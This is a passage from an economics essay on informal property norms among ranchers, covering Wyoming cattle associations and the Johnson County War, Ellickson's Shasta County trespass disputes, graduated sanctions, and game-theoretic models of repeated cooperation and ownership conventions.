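According to Alston and colleagues, the associations kept other cattlemen out fairly well until the early 1880s. The price of steers in Chicago rose from $4.42 per hundred pounds in 1879 to $7.52 in 1882. Lawyers, bankers and senators from the eastern states invested in ranches, and for a while the railways carried as many cattle west as east.

Many of the new companies were large and used the land laws, often fraudulently, to get title to part of a range. An association could not remove a company that owned some of the water and could pay for its own roundup. The Montana notice of 1883 also came too late, by its signers' own account. The economist Gary Libecap argues in *Bureaucratic Opposition to the Assignment of Property Rights* that common use of the land encouraged overgrazing, and that two federal departments had an interest in opposing the ranchers'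 private claims.

Around 1880, federal advisers proposed selling or leasing large tracts of grazing land to the ranchers, who did not support the idea because they preferred their customary rights, which were free. By 1884, however, the National Cattle Growers' Association was hearing calls for Congress to grant leases. The Wyoming delegates, who had opposed the earlier proposals most loudly, were now the keenest supporters of leasing. Congress refused, partly because its members feared that a few big owners would monopolise the land.

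### Wyoming turns custom into law

Wyoming cattlemen got legal backing another way, through the territorial legislature. In 1882 stockmen held 55 percent of the seats, and at least a third of the legislators belonged to the Wyoming Stock Growers' Association. The Maverick Law of 1884 gave the association legal control over when the roundup took place, who could join it and what happened to unbranded calves.

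Mavericks now in effect belonged to the association, which used the proceeds to pay for inspectors and detectives, 22 at the peak. It also confiscated cattle from non-members and sold them at auction. The owners could ask for the money, but the association decided what counted as proof of ownership. It alone decided whom to refuse membership for "bad character".

By then the state enforced exclusion, so it was no longer a norm. A rancher shut out under the old custom lost his neighbours' help, but under the Maverick Law he could lose his herd. Morriss contrasts this with Montana, where cattlemen never gained the same political control and the associations got on much better with outsiders. Montana's ranchers briefly forbade their cowboys to own cattle, then dropped the rule because cowboys took better care of a herd that included a few of their own cows. Morriss concludes that the Wyoming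 cattlemen could be so oppressive only because they had gained control of the government. His comparison covers just two territories, and Wyoming also had an unusually large group of farmers in the north-east, where streams ran reliably in summer and irrigation canals were cheaper to dig.

### The Johnson County War

The Wyoming association weakened in the late 1880s. The winter of 1886–87 bankrupted many of its members, and by 1889 membership had fallen from 349 to 183. The association disbanded its detective bureau in 1888. The legislature moved control of the roundup to a public board, and then repealed the Maverick Law in 1891.

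In 1892, small ranchers and farmers in the north formed a rival association and announced their own roundup, a month before the legal one. McFerrin and Wills say this set off the war. The table above suggests why the early roundup was such a threat. Twenty small owners who could never have afforded separate roundups could now share one, and whoever gathered the cattle first could brand the mavericks first.

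Several leading members of the old association hired gunmen from across the West. They said they wanted to rid northern Wyoming of cattle thieves. Some people probably were stealing cattle, but ranchers also used the accusation to frighten homesteaders. Under the Maverick Law, even branding a stray orphan calf could count as theft. The organisers also meant to take over the courthouse in Buffalo, the seat of Johnson County.

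The force set out on its 120-mile march on 6 April. Fifty miles short of Buffalo it stopped to attack some alleged rustlers at a ranch, which took all day and lost it the advantage of surprise. The county sheriff, Red Angus, raised more than 200 men and besieged the invaders in another ranch house. Wyoming's governor appealed to President Benjamin Harrison, and on 13 April federal troops rescued the invaders and arrested them. The invaders all eventually went free. Local people ransacked many of the organisers' ranches, and that autumn the Democrats beat the cattlemen's allies, the Republicans, in every county but one.

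McFerrin and Wills explain the violence with a model that economists first built for land conflicts in Brazil. In the model, L is the value of the land, β is the chance that the ranchers hold it by their own efforts, and θ is the chance that the federal government steps in for the homesteader if the ranchers fail. The homesteader gets the land only if the ranchers fail and the government acts, so his expected gain is (1 − β)θL, less the cost of his efforts. The ranchers' expected gain is βL + (1 − β)(1 − θ)L, less the cost of their efforts.

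Suppose the land is worth $10,000 and hiring gunmen would raise β from 0.5 to 0.6. The gunmen are then worth 0.1 × θ × $10,000 to the ranchers, which is $200 if θ is 0.2 and $600 if θ is 0.6. Federal sympathy for homesteaders can therefore make ranchers fight harder. Each side's chances also depend on how many people it has. When one side is certain to win, the other gives way, so violence is most likely when the two are closely matched. McFerrin and Wills argue that they were closely matched in north-eastern Wyoming in 1892, and that every other condition in their model had also shifted towards violence.

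Two of those conditions are doubtful. Land may have become more valuable to farmers, since crop prices rose almost 38 percent between 1884 and 1891, but cattle prices fell 29 percent, so it is not clear that the range was worth more to ranchers. Federal support for homesteaders had also weakened. William Sparks, who ran the General Land Office, the agency in charge of public land, had pursued ranchers' fraudulent claims until the Secretary of the Interior forced him out in 1887. Alston and colleagues report that his successor was friendlier to ranchers. The model also depends on homesteaders reacting more strongly than ranchers to changing conditions. The collapse of the association's power, which nobody disputes, explains the timing more simply.

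Organised warfare of this kind was rare, but the custom kept the peace mainly among the cattlemen themselves. Anderson and Hill (1978), in *An American Experiment in Anarcho-Capitalism*, argue that the frontier was less wild than legend has it, despite its lack of formal government. Alston and colleagues also find only scattered violence on the open range, but they attribute much of the calm to homesteaders expecting to lose. Settlers stayed away from land that armed riders patrolled, and local courts usually sided with the ranchers. Sheep herders, who like the cattlemen had no legal title to the range, fared worse. Alston and colleagues cite a count of 120 clashes with cattlemen, in which 50 herders and members of their families died.

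### Barbed wire and the Act of 1885

Cheap barbed wire lowered the cost of fencing a boundary. According to McFerrin and Wills, the inflation-adjusted price of a hundred pounds fell from $308 in 1874 to $86 in 1885 and $40 in 1897. Homesteaders gained because Wyoming followed the open-range rule, which had left farmers who could not afford a fence without protection.

Ranchers gained even more per acre, because the length of a fence grows more slowly than the area inside it. A square farm of 160 acres needs two miles of fence, or 66 feet per acre, while a square range of 50,000 acres needs about 35 miles, or less than 4 feet per acre. Fences also worked against people who ignored custom. Exclusion from the roundup kept out only people who needed to take part in it, but wire also stopped homesteaders, travellers and other people's cattle.

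Much of the land that ranchers fenced was public. Congress had made this easier when it subsidised the railways with land. It divided the land along each line into one-mile squares and gave the companies every other one, like the black squares on a chessboard. Each public square therefore had private land on all four sides, and anyone who owned or controlled the private squares could shut the public out of the rest.

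Settlers complained to the General Land Office, which sent agents west and reported on illegal fencing in 1884. Members of Congress objected that cattle companies were depriving citizens of their right to enter and settle public land and were blocking travel across it. The Unlawful Inclosures Act of 1885 therefore banned fences that enclosed public land without a legal claim to it, and the ranchers' customary rights did not count as a legal claim.

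For years the government did little to enforce the Act. Many senators had interests in ranching, and the War Department did nothing when Sparks asked it to pull down illegal fences in Wyoming. Serious enforcement began in 1901, when President Roosevelt sent in the cavalry. Ranchers who had faced down homesteaders moved their herds rather than fight soldiers, and homestead claims rose quickly, helped by high wheat prices.

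The 1885 Act still governs access to the chessboard of public and private land. Iron Bar Holdings owns a ranch of fifty square miles in Wyoming with 27 parcels of public land among its squares. In 2020 and 2021, elk hunters reached some of these parcels by "corner crossing", stepping diagonally from one public square to the next where their corners meet. On the second trip they used a ladder to avoid touching the ranch's signposts. The company sued for trespass because the hunters had passed through its airspace. On 18 March 2025 the Tenth Circuit ruled for the hunters. According to Bloomberg Law's *Hunters Prevail in Appeal of Ranch Owner's Corner-Crossing Suit* (2025), the judges held that the Act overrides the state trespass law that the hunters had probably broken, as long as they did not touch the company's ground.

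## How do neighbours punish someone who keeps crossing the line?

Shutting a cattleman out of the roundup worked on the open plains because he could not afford to gather his herd alone. Most ranchers in modern Shasta County fenced in their cattle and did not need a joint roundup, so their neighbours needed other ways to deal with an owner whose animals kept getting out. Ellickson lists four, in rising order of seriousness: self-help, complaints to county officials, informal claims for money, and lawsuits. Residents thought a victim should start with self-help, and few went as far as claiming money.

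### Gossip, threats and rifles

The mildest kind of self-help was gossip. One resident told Ellickson of deliberately spreading gossip about a traditionalist, a rancher who let cattle wander in the mountains all summer. The rancher had been "impolite" when he came to collect some strays, and he apologised after the gossip spread. Gossip worked best against people who meant to stay. Some ranching families had lived in the foothills for generations, and a member who was slow to fetch a stray could permanently damage the family's reputation.

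When talk failed, people thought a victim was justified in threatening something worse, and perhaps in doing it. Two landowners admitted that they had driven stray cattle to a place where the owner would have great trouble getting them back. Six said they had threatened to kill an animal if it came in again. Killing a trespassing animal is a crime in California, but Ellickson learned the names of two people who had shot stray cattle. Another landowner had run a neighbour's steer into a fence. One rancher, tired of a trespassing bull, told a senior law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate it. The official replied that he "would have deaf ears", and the rancher said he then castrated the bull.

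Ellickson could not tell how often people used violence. Six threats among twenty-eight landowners is a high rate, but he had sought out people with trespass troubles. Better evidence is that cattle owners took the danger seriously. One traditionalist said he answered ranchette owners' complaints because he feared they would poison or shoot his stock. A rural judge said a vicious animal was likely to "disappear" if its owner did not control it.

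Long-established ranchers took pride in settling things themselves and called officials only about rustlers. Most people who called officials were ranchette owners with little experience of country life. According to Brad Bogue, the animal control officer, half of the callers already knew whose animal it was, so they probably hoped the owner would listen to an official sooner than to a neighbour. In closed range, officials might mention impounding the animal or prosecuting its owner, but this was mostly bluff, and the county never impounded a stray if it could find the owner. Norman Wagoner, a former county supervisor, preferred to call the local ranchers together and advise them to put pressure on the offender or risk having the range closed.

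Claims for money were rarer, and people looked down on them. Only one rancher told Ellickson that he had paid a claim for the cost of feeding his strays, and he called the claim a "cheap move." People disapproved even more of hiring a lawyer.

Ellickson ranks a threat to shoot a cow as a less serious penalty than a bill for the cow's feed. The ranking makes sense if residents cared less about the harm a penalty did than about how far it took a quarrel out of the neighbourhood. Neighbours who had traded threats could still make up over a broken fence, whereas sending a bill meant treating a neighbour as a stranger in a business deal.

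### Frank Ellis

All of these methods were hard to use against Frank Ellis, whose cattle ate Larry Brennan's hay. Ellis, a rancher and real estate broker, came to the county in about 1973, aged 58, and bought 2,500 acres near Oak Run. By 1981 his cowboys were moving two to three thousand cattle around an area where almost every other rancher used fences. His holdings did not adjoin one another, so the herds grazed other people's land as they crossed it. Ellis wrongly believed that open range allowed this wherever there was no fence. The speculators who owned much of the land didn't mind, because the cattle kept the brush down, but the ranchette owners around Oak Run did.

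Ellis's neighbours could see that he didn't care what they thought of him. They guessed that he might care what other big ranchers thought, so they reported him to the board of the Cattlemen's Association, but he didn't care about the cattlemen's opinion either. The association's president later told a public hearing that informal pressure would not work on Ellis because he "hasn't been [in the County] all that long", although he had been there about nine years. According to one resident, some people went further and stole his cattle. The resident suggested that Ellis should wear a T-shirt saying that everyone in Oak Run ate his beef.

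The threat of a closure persuaded Ellis to fence three miles of road, but the fence didn't help the ranchette owners whose land lay between it and his ranch. The trespasses finally stopped when beef prices fell and his banks seized the hundreds of cattle he had bought on credit. When he left the county, he ordered his men to destroy the fence.

### The two quarrels that reached lawyers

Doug Heinz, a craftsman from southern California, moved in 1978 to a twenty-acre ranchette about a mile from Ellis's ranch. Ellis's cattle got through or over Heinz's five-strand fence three or four times in 1979, and at first Heinz followed custom and telephoned. Ellis's men chased the cattle around the field to tire them before driving them out, which damaged the fence. The men never repaired it. One snowy day they dropped hay for 200 cattle in Heinz's narrow driveway, and the cows frightened his small children.

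Heinz bought a shotgun and called the sheriff, and Ellis told people that Heinz had begun to talk of "dead cattle". The next time cattle broke in, Heinz kept three of them for three months without telling Ellis. By Heinz's account, Ellis eventually asked for the cattle and promised to pay for their feed, but then refused to pay and called Heinz "boy" whenever he mentioned the bill.

In January 1981 Heinz filed a small claim for $750. Eight days later Ellis, who had a lawyer on retainer, sued Heinz for $11,500. He accused Heinz of shooting two of his cows and of letting three animals he was holding lose weight. Heinz called the shooting charge "100 percent lies" and hired a lawyer. In December they settled for $300 in damages and $100 towards Heinz's legal fees, which Ellis's insurer paid. By then Heinz was leading the campaign to close the range.

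The other, smaller dispute began in about 1978, when Tom Hailey found Curtis McCall's cattle on forest land near Oak Run that the Hailey family had owned for three generations. McCall acted as if they had strayed in. Hailey later found a block of salt there, of the kind ranchers put out for their herds, and concluded that McCall had brought the cattle in on purpose and lied about it. Hailey took the salt and saw a lawyer, and McCall agreed to pay a small sum.

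Both cases arose in open range, yet the law favoured the victim in each, because McCall's trespass was deliberate and Ellis's cattle had broken through what looked like a lawful fence. Both victims had tried to settle the matter directly before they saw a lawyer, and both believed the other man had been dishonest. Ellickson stresses that none of the four was well versed in local custom. Ellis, Heinz and McCall were fairly recent arrivals, and Hailey was reclusive and spent much of his time outside the county.

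Dishonesty may matter as much as being an outsider. The customary remedy starts with an apology, which does not help a victim whose neighbour denies the facts or breaks his word. Both disputes involved a dishonest outsider, so these two cases cannot separate the explanations.

### Why people try to "get even"

Residents thought a wronged neighbour should retaliate just enough to "get even". One reason for restraint is that even careful owners have accidents, such as when a tree falls on a fence or a visitor leaves a gate open.

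Suppose that each of two careful neighbours has a 5 percent chance in any season of letting an animal through by accident. At least one accident will then happen in nearly one season in ten (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975). If the neighbours end all cooperation for good after the first accident, which game theorists call a grim trigger, they will cooperate for only about ten seasons on average (1 ÷ 0.0975), with a 13 percent chance of getting through twenty. If they instead answer each accident with a small penalty, such as a day's work on the fence worth $30, it costs each of them an average of $1.50 a season, and they can go on cooperating for as long as they both live there.

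The grim trigger is even less suitable for a larger group. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, a chapter on village resources from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, considers people who share a fishery or a pasture. If one of them breaks the rules and the rest retaliate by doing the same, they ruin the resource for everybody. Villagers also break rules inadvertently in hard times. The chapter therefore favours penalties that fall only on the offender and can start with an enquiry or a warning.

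However, getting even does too little to deter somebody who trespasses on purpose. If a rancher's cattle eat $20 of grass each time and the victim notices only half the time, a rancher who pays for every loss the victim notices still gains $10 per visit on average. Repetition helps the victim tell such a person from an unlucky one. Suppose that one owner in ten is careless and has a 50 percent chance of a stray each season, while the others have a 5 percent chance. After one season with a stray, the chance that the owner is careless is about 53 percent. It rises to 92 percent after two such seasons in a row and 99 percent after three. A victim who starts with mild punishments and makes them harsher with each stray will therefore seldom punish a careful neighbour harshly.

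### Rising penalties on shared land

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made graduated sanctions famous. These are penalties that start mild and become harsher if the offence continues, as when Maine's lobster fishers knot an offender's buoy line before they cut one. They were the fifth of eight "design principles" in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, which seemed to characterise institutions able to manage shared forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for a long time. Ostrom regarded the list as speculative, and she thought the most important feature of such penalties was that they were forgiving at first.

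Villages in rural Japan had written codes that set out a scale of penalties, according to research by Margaret McKean cited by FAO. Patrols confiscated whatever an offender had taken from the common land, along with his tools and horse. The village kept the harvest and returned the tools and horse only after he had apologised and paid a fine in sake. If the offence was serious or the apology poor, the head of his household or a temple priest had to apologise for him and offer a larger fine. After that the village could shun him, first socially and then in business, though people still helped him with funerals and fires. He might have to wear a bright red belt or odd socks so that nobody forgot his offence. As a last resort, the village could banish him.

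Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked Ostrom's design principles against later research. They collected 91 studies and coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. For every principle, at least twice as many cases supported it as contradicted it. Success was significantly associated with graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that start small and increase with repeated offences. This association does not show which caused the other, since people who already get on well may find it easier to be lenient with a first offender.

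Older records give less support for rising fines, though some Dutch commons did use them. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) covers the written rules of 24 commons over several centuries, ten in the Netherlands, seven in England and seven in Spain.

| Common and year | Offence | First time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coevorden, 1617 | Putting unbranded animals on the common | 1 daalder | 1 daalder more | Loss of the animals |
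| Exel, 1621 | Keeping too many sheep | 6 stuivers a sheep | 12 stuivers a sheep | An amount to be decided |
| Raalterwoold, 1806 | Collecting manure | 2 gulden | 6 gulden | 12 gulden, and 12 each time after |

Such graduated sanctions were rare, though, with a share of 7 percent in the Dutch records, 1 percent in the Spanish and none in the English. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no penalty. Spanish commoners often varied penalties in other ways, and penalties on the commons could depend on the offender's rank or on whether he acted by day or at night. De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions were much less important than Ostrom's followers have supposed.

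This is good evidence that a common can last for centuries without a written scale of fines. It is weaker evidence about what commoners did to one another, because archives preserve records of fines but not of warnings. Shasta's residents left no written scale either. In Teelin Bay, in Ireland, salmon fishers took turns at the best spots. FAO reports that "pointed whispering gossip" was enough to stop anyone from cheating twice, but a historian who had only the bay's documents would find no sanctions.

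### Rising penalties in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the order of penalties while holding everything else fixed, and the results of one went against Ostrom's principle. In *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model*, Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues (2015) had participants make decisions in two stages and fined anyone caught taking the risky option. The fines rose after a first conviction for some participants and fell for others. Falling fines reduced risky behaviour more, as the researchers' model had predicted.

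An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose an offender has an even chance of being caught each time, and the two possible fines are $10 and $30. Someone who offends twice would pay an average total of $15 if the small fine comes first and $25 if the large one does. Most of the deterrence comes from the first fine because the second applies only to people caught twice.

The experiment does not settle the matter for neighbours, because its participants broke the rule by choice. Neighbours go easy on a first stray cow mainly because it may have been an accident, and nobody in the experiment had to judge that. The experiment did give some support to a mild first penalty. Past convictions deterred participants even though they were no more likely to be caught afterwards, so a first penalty can have an effect beyond its size.

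*The deterrence effect of linear versus convex fines* reports an experiment in which participants played polluting firms that needed permits for their emissions. They were more likely to pollute without enough permits when the fine rose more than proportionally with the size of the violation. This happened because of the prices sellers asked for permits, so the result is a poor guide to how neighbours, who have no such market, respond to penalties.

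Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) ran an experiment closer to the situation of neighbours, in which punishing people also affected how much those people could contribute later. Even groups that cooperated badly at the start did well if they punished patiently. Rockenbach and Wolff infer that a group needs to agree on the right "dose" of punishment. Similarly, a Shasta farmer who shoots a rancher's cows makes it harder for the rancher to pay for his half of a fence.

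### Feuds, wrong targets and unequal force

Getting even works only if both neighbours agree on how much harm each has done. If each overestimates the harm done to him by a quarter and retaliates for the full amount he thinks he suffered, a $40 injury brings a $50 reply, then one of $62.50, and the tenth reply does about $370 of damage, although both have tried to be fair. If each overlooked more than a fifth of what he thought he had suffered, the replies would get smaller. The Shasta custom of bearing small losses allows for this kind of error.

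Heinz and Ellis did not have that leeway. Heinz kept the three cows in return for a battered fence, Ellis refused to pay for their feed, and then they sued each other. The money settlement did not end the quarrel, because Heinz's petition to close the range was already before the county.

Neighbours can also punish the wrong person. Nobody proved who shot Ellis's cows, if anyone did, and he had given many people a motive. Secret penalties, like Maine's cut trap lines, make this problem worse. FAO says people may falsely accuse a rival out of revenge, or report their enemies and protect their friends, so it suggests that even a small village may need a central authority, provided the villagers think it fair. One survey it cites found that farmers routinely kept the rules in thirteen of fourteen irrigation systems they owned and guarded, but in only five of eleven without guards.

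Self-help may also favour the neighbour with more resources. Reuben and Riedl's *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* reports an experiment in which some members gained enough from a common project that contributing was in their own interest. These groups were less effective than ordinary groups at using penalties to raise everyone's contributions, and they aimed penalties less at the worst free riders. Ellis, who had cowboys and a lawyer, could answer a $750 claim with a far larger one, while several of his neighbours paid for fences.

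Violence against cattle partly evens this out, because anyone with a rifle can shoot at a large herd on unfenced land. That is why the traditionalist took ranchette owners' complaints seriously. But the threat protects only people who are willing to commit a crime and expect to get away with it. The rancher who castrated the bull had an official's promise to ignore it, which a newcomer like Heinz could hardly have counted on.

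## Does respect for boundaries depend on meeting again?

Neighbours respond to trespassing cattle with gossip or a rifle shot only after the cattle have eaten the grass. The threat of that response can restrain a rancher only if he expects to be around, and to care, when it comes. This suggests that neighbours respect boundaries because they will meet again, and game theorists have worked out when expecting to meet again is enough to restrain a purely selfish person. But people also leave alone the property of strangers they will never see again. Either trespassing can leave the trespasser worse off even in a single encounter, or many people simply think it is wrong.

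### When a lapse costs more than it saves

Suppose two ranchers share a boundary. Each spends c a season, in wire and time, to control his animals. If one stops, his animals do h of damage to the other. In any one season, a rancher saves c by neglecting his fence, whatever the other does. But if both neglect their fences, each loses h, and when h is larger than c, both would have been better off mending them.

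Now suppose that they will be neighbours indefinitely, and that each controls his animals until the other lapses and then stops for good. Write δ for the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a rancher gives to next season compared with this one. Keeping the boundary costs him c now, δc for next season, δ²c for the season after and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). If he lapses, he pays nothing this season, because his neighbour's fence is still up. From next season he loses h every season, which adds up to δh/(1 − δ). Keeping the boundary is no more expensive than lapsing when

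c/(1 − δ) ≤ δh/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ c/h.

With c = $20 and h = $50, the threshold discount factor is 0.4. A rancher with a discount factor of 0.5 would pay $40 in total to maintain the boundary and lose $50 by letting it lapse, so he mends the fence. At 0.3, he would pay about $29 to maintain it and lose about $21 by letting it lapse, so he doesn't mend the fence.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance of moving away. A rancher who values next year's dollar at 95 cents would still mend the fence even if he thought he was slightly more likely than not to move away within the year. Ranching families who have stayed for generations are much more likely than that to remain.

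But if the neighbour can hurt him by only $10, c/h is 2, and no discount factor is high enough. A rancher with several hundred cattle beside a gardener with one dog is roughly in this position. The gardener might lose far more than $20 to the cattle, but a selfish rancher considers only what the gardener can do to him.

Game theorists study the same problem as the repeated donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* defines this as a game in which a player can accept a loss to give the other a larger benefit, which here is a season without the neighbour's cattle. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) examines simulated players who learn the game by trial and error and remember only the previous round. When they seldom experiment, just three ways of playing can last. One is to lapse every time, which is stable at any discount factor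 because nobody gains by being the only person to mend a fence. Respect for the boundary is therefore possible when δ ≥ c/h, but not guaranteed.

The second is the grim trigger. The third, win-stay, lose-shift, is more forgiving, because after a lapse both neighbours neglect their fences for only one season and then start maintaining them again. Forgiveness suits people whose animals sometimes escape by accident, but it requires more patience. With the figures above, a lapse saves $20 now and costs an extra $30 next season, when the rancher loses $50 instead of paying $20, so the threshold rises from 0.4 to two-thirds. If h were only $40, a lapse would save $20 and cost an extra $20, and only a rancher who didn't discount the future at all would refrain. This agrees with the simulations, in which only the grim trigger could support cooperation when the benefit was twice the cost.

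In experiments, people's cooperation depends only loosely on how likely they are to meet again. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many laboratory games and found that players were more likely to cooperate when, in theory, cooperation could be sustained. But *Facing the Grim Truth* reports that a significant proportion of people always defect even when the game is likely enough to continue for a grim trigger (refusing to cooperate again after one defection) to work, while some cooperate in games they play only once.

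### Adding the water supply

Neighbours who deal with each other on many matters can protect cooperation on one by threatening to end it on another. Suppose the rancher also draws water through a ditch that crosses the gardener's land. He pays $5 a season towards the ditch, and the gardener could cost him $50 by neglecting it. If any lapse ends cooperation on both matters, the rancher saves at most $25 by lapsing and later loses $60 a season. The threshold discount factor for both matters together is 25/60, or about 0.42, whereas no discount factor was enough for the cattle alone.

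Cooperation over water alone requires a discount factor of only 0.1, so the rancher has a strong incentive to maintain the ditch, and the gardener can use part of that incentive to protect the garden. At a discount factor of 0.5, losing the water next season would cost the rancher the equivalent of $25 today, while neglecting the ditch would save him $5. The $20 difference is enough to cover the $15 shortfall in his incentive to control the cattle.

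Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out this logic for firms that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high. They found that contact in many markets helps under some conditions but not all. Neubauer (1999) points out that when the firms and the markets are identical, pooling the markets changes nothing. Similarly, two boundary fences, each with c = $20 and h = $50, have a joint threshold of 40/100, or 0.4, the same as one fence alone.

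This gives a more exact reason why the mental accounts that Shasta's ranchers kept across water, fences and strays might matter. The accounts are valuable because they link different matters, especially where one neighbour is vulnerable over grass and the other over water. Ellickson suggests that the traditionalists, who let their cattle roam the mountains in summer, were less scrupulous because their ties with the people who met the cattle were simpler and shorter-lived. The formula would predict this, but fencing a mountain lease also costs more, which raises c, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

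### Punishment by people who lost nothing

A wandering herd may cross the land of many people whom its owner rarely meets. Suppose he passes twenty landowners in turn, one a season. If only the landowner he wrongs ever responds, that response comes twenty seasons later, and with c = $20 and h = $50 he needs a discount factor of about 0.955 instead of 0.4 to respect boundaries. If all the others hear of the lapse and respond as if he had trespassed on their own land, the threshold returns to 0.4. If only half of them hear, the threshold is 20/(0.5 × 50), or 0.8. If fewer than two in five hear, no discount factor is high enough.

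Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement, even among strangers, if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises the labels in a systematic way. Members then don't need to know a stranger's whole history. Membership of a roundup or a harbour gang is such a label, and gossip can supply one where there is no organisation.

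Kandori also found that cooperation can survive among strangers who cannot recognise one another. Each person cooperates until somebody cheats him, and from then on he cheats everyone he meets. The cheating spreads and eventually reaches the person who started it. Wolitzky (2022) thinks this result makes cooperation look too easy, as he explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this research. If each member of a large anonymous population has even a small chance of being someone who always cheats, cooperation collapses however patient the others are.

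A selfish person can pass as one more incorrigible cheat. In a town of a thousand where about one person in a hundred always cheats, there may be nine, ten or eleven such people. One more changes the general level of cheating so little that nobody responds to it, so selfish people have no reason to behave better than the incorrigible ones.

Recognising people isn't enough to sustain respect for boundaries if each pair seldom meets. A person learns about only one other person at each encounter, and by the time he knows enough about everybody, any punishment is too distant to matter. Gossip solves this because two neighbours who stop to talk can exchange opinions of everyone they know. The foothills around Oak Run had the incorrigible people Wolitzky describes, and by one resident's account, people there gossiped "all the time". But Frank Ellis didn't care how his neighbours labelled him, so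 gossip was almost no penalty for him.

### When the end is in sight

If two ranchers know which season of dealings will be their last, the argument for restraint fails. Nobody can punish a lapse in the final season, so both lapse. In the season before, each knows that the other will lapse next time whatever he does, so he has no reason to hold back then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Kreps and colleagues (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, state that cheating at every stage is the only Nash equilibrium of such a game. Hamilton College's *Game Theory* explains that trigger strategies avoid this problem because the players have no fixed final period and always expect that there may be another. The same is true of ranchers who know that they will die or sell up some day, but not when.

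Kreps and colleagues set out to explain why people in experiments cooperated in games with a known end. They proposed that a player may be unsure what the other is like. Suppose a selfish rancher has one season left after this one, and there is an even chance that his neighbour will control his animals, including in the final season, unless somebody lets him down. If the rancher pays $20 now to stay on good terms, he has an even chance of avoiding $50 of damage next season, which is worth $25 if he doesn't discount the future. He therefore pays, and stops cooperating only in the final season. With many seasons left, a much smaller chance of having such a neighbour would persuade him.

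Pedro Dal Bó compared games of fixed length with games in which a random draw decided after each round whether to continue. He found that the prospect of more rounds significantly reduced opportunism, by close to the amount the theory predicted. But people can still cooperate when they know which round will be the last. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the stakes and length of a game significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start. If everyone reasoned backwards from the last round, neither would make a difference.

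Outside the laboratory, people rarely know so clearly that they are dealing with each other for the last time. Ellickson's explanation for the whaling lawsuits from the Sea of Okhotsk depends on captains seeing that their trade was ending, and the dates fit it poorly. Ellis is a better example, because he ordered his men to destroy his roadside fence when he left. But he had never been a careful neighbour, so leaving may have changed his behaviour very little.

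### Owner fights, intruder yields

Property can also be safe when nobody expects to meet again. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed this with a game about animals competing for territory. Suppose an owner and an intruder contest a prize worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight loses 6 points through injury. A "hawk" always fights and has an even chance of winning against another fighter. A "dove" shares the prize with another dove but retreats if its opponent fights. A "bourgeois" fights when it is the owner and yields when it is the intruder. Each animal is equally likely to be the owner or the intruder.

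If every player is bourgeois, fighting as an owner and retreating as an intruder, the owner always keeps the prize. Each player gets 4 half of the time, an average of 2. A hawk, which always fights, also gets 4 as an owner, but as an intruder it gains 4 or loses 6 with equal chance, an average of −1. Its overall average is 1.5, so it does worse than the bourgeois players. If an injury took away only 2, the hawk would average 1 as an intruder and 2.5 overall, and would do better than them.

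| Strategy among bourgeois animals | Average gain if losing a fight costs 6 | Average gain if losing a fight costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 2 | 2 |
| Hawk | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Dove | 1 | 1 |

Against a bourgeois opponent, with a prize of v and an injury of k, another bourgeois animal averages v/2 and a hawk averages (3v − k)/4, so the convention is stable when k is greater than v. Neither payoff includes a discount factor, so the two may be strangers. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, argued more generally that where contestants can tell an owner from a later arrival, using that difference to avoid a fight is stable. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a computer game in which people had to find berries in bushes to stay alive and chose whether to fight or flee when they reached the same bush. The intruder gave way, as intruding butterflies do in contests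 over territory.

This explanation doesn't account for why the opposite convention, under which owners give way to intruders, is rare in nature even though it can evolve under the same conditions. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* suggests that the basic game is wrong to assume that everyone can tell who the owner is. Real owners go away for a time, and intruders mistake themselves for owners. Adding such confusion to the game can widen the range of conditions in which respect for ownership is stable.

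Eswaran and Neary argue that respect is more than a convention, because evolution has given people a stronger attachment to things they possessed first or worked on, so owners fight harder. An invented example shows how this could deter intruders. Suppose each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If both value a field at 4, each puts in effort worth 1 and expects a net gain of 1. If the owner values it at 6, the intruder's chance falls to 40 percent and his expected gain to 0.64. If getting to the field uses up 0.8, the intruder would go only in the first case.

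Both versions explain why people don't seize what somebody is holding, but neither directly explains why a rancher pays to keep his own animals at home, since cattle that wander onto empty pasture meet no owner to fight. Part of the reason is that a landowner may shoot them. If a $500 cow eats $20 of grass on each visit, letting it wander loses money on average once the chance of its being shot exceeds 4 percent per visit. This threat can deter a rancher who doesn't know the landowner. But shooting the cow doesn't recover the grass and risks prosecution, so a landowner who shoots must be either angry or trying to prevent further trespass.

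The convention also protects possession better than property. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) uses the game to study how the two are connected, and whaling customs show how they differ. Under "fast-fish, loose-fish", a crew held its whale by a line that any rival could see. Under "iron holds the whale", a rival who found a harpooned whale unattended could have taken it without a fight. Something besides the fear of a fight had to hold him back, such as the mark on the harpoon, the prospect of meeting the first crew or a sense of what was right.

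### A stranger's wallet

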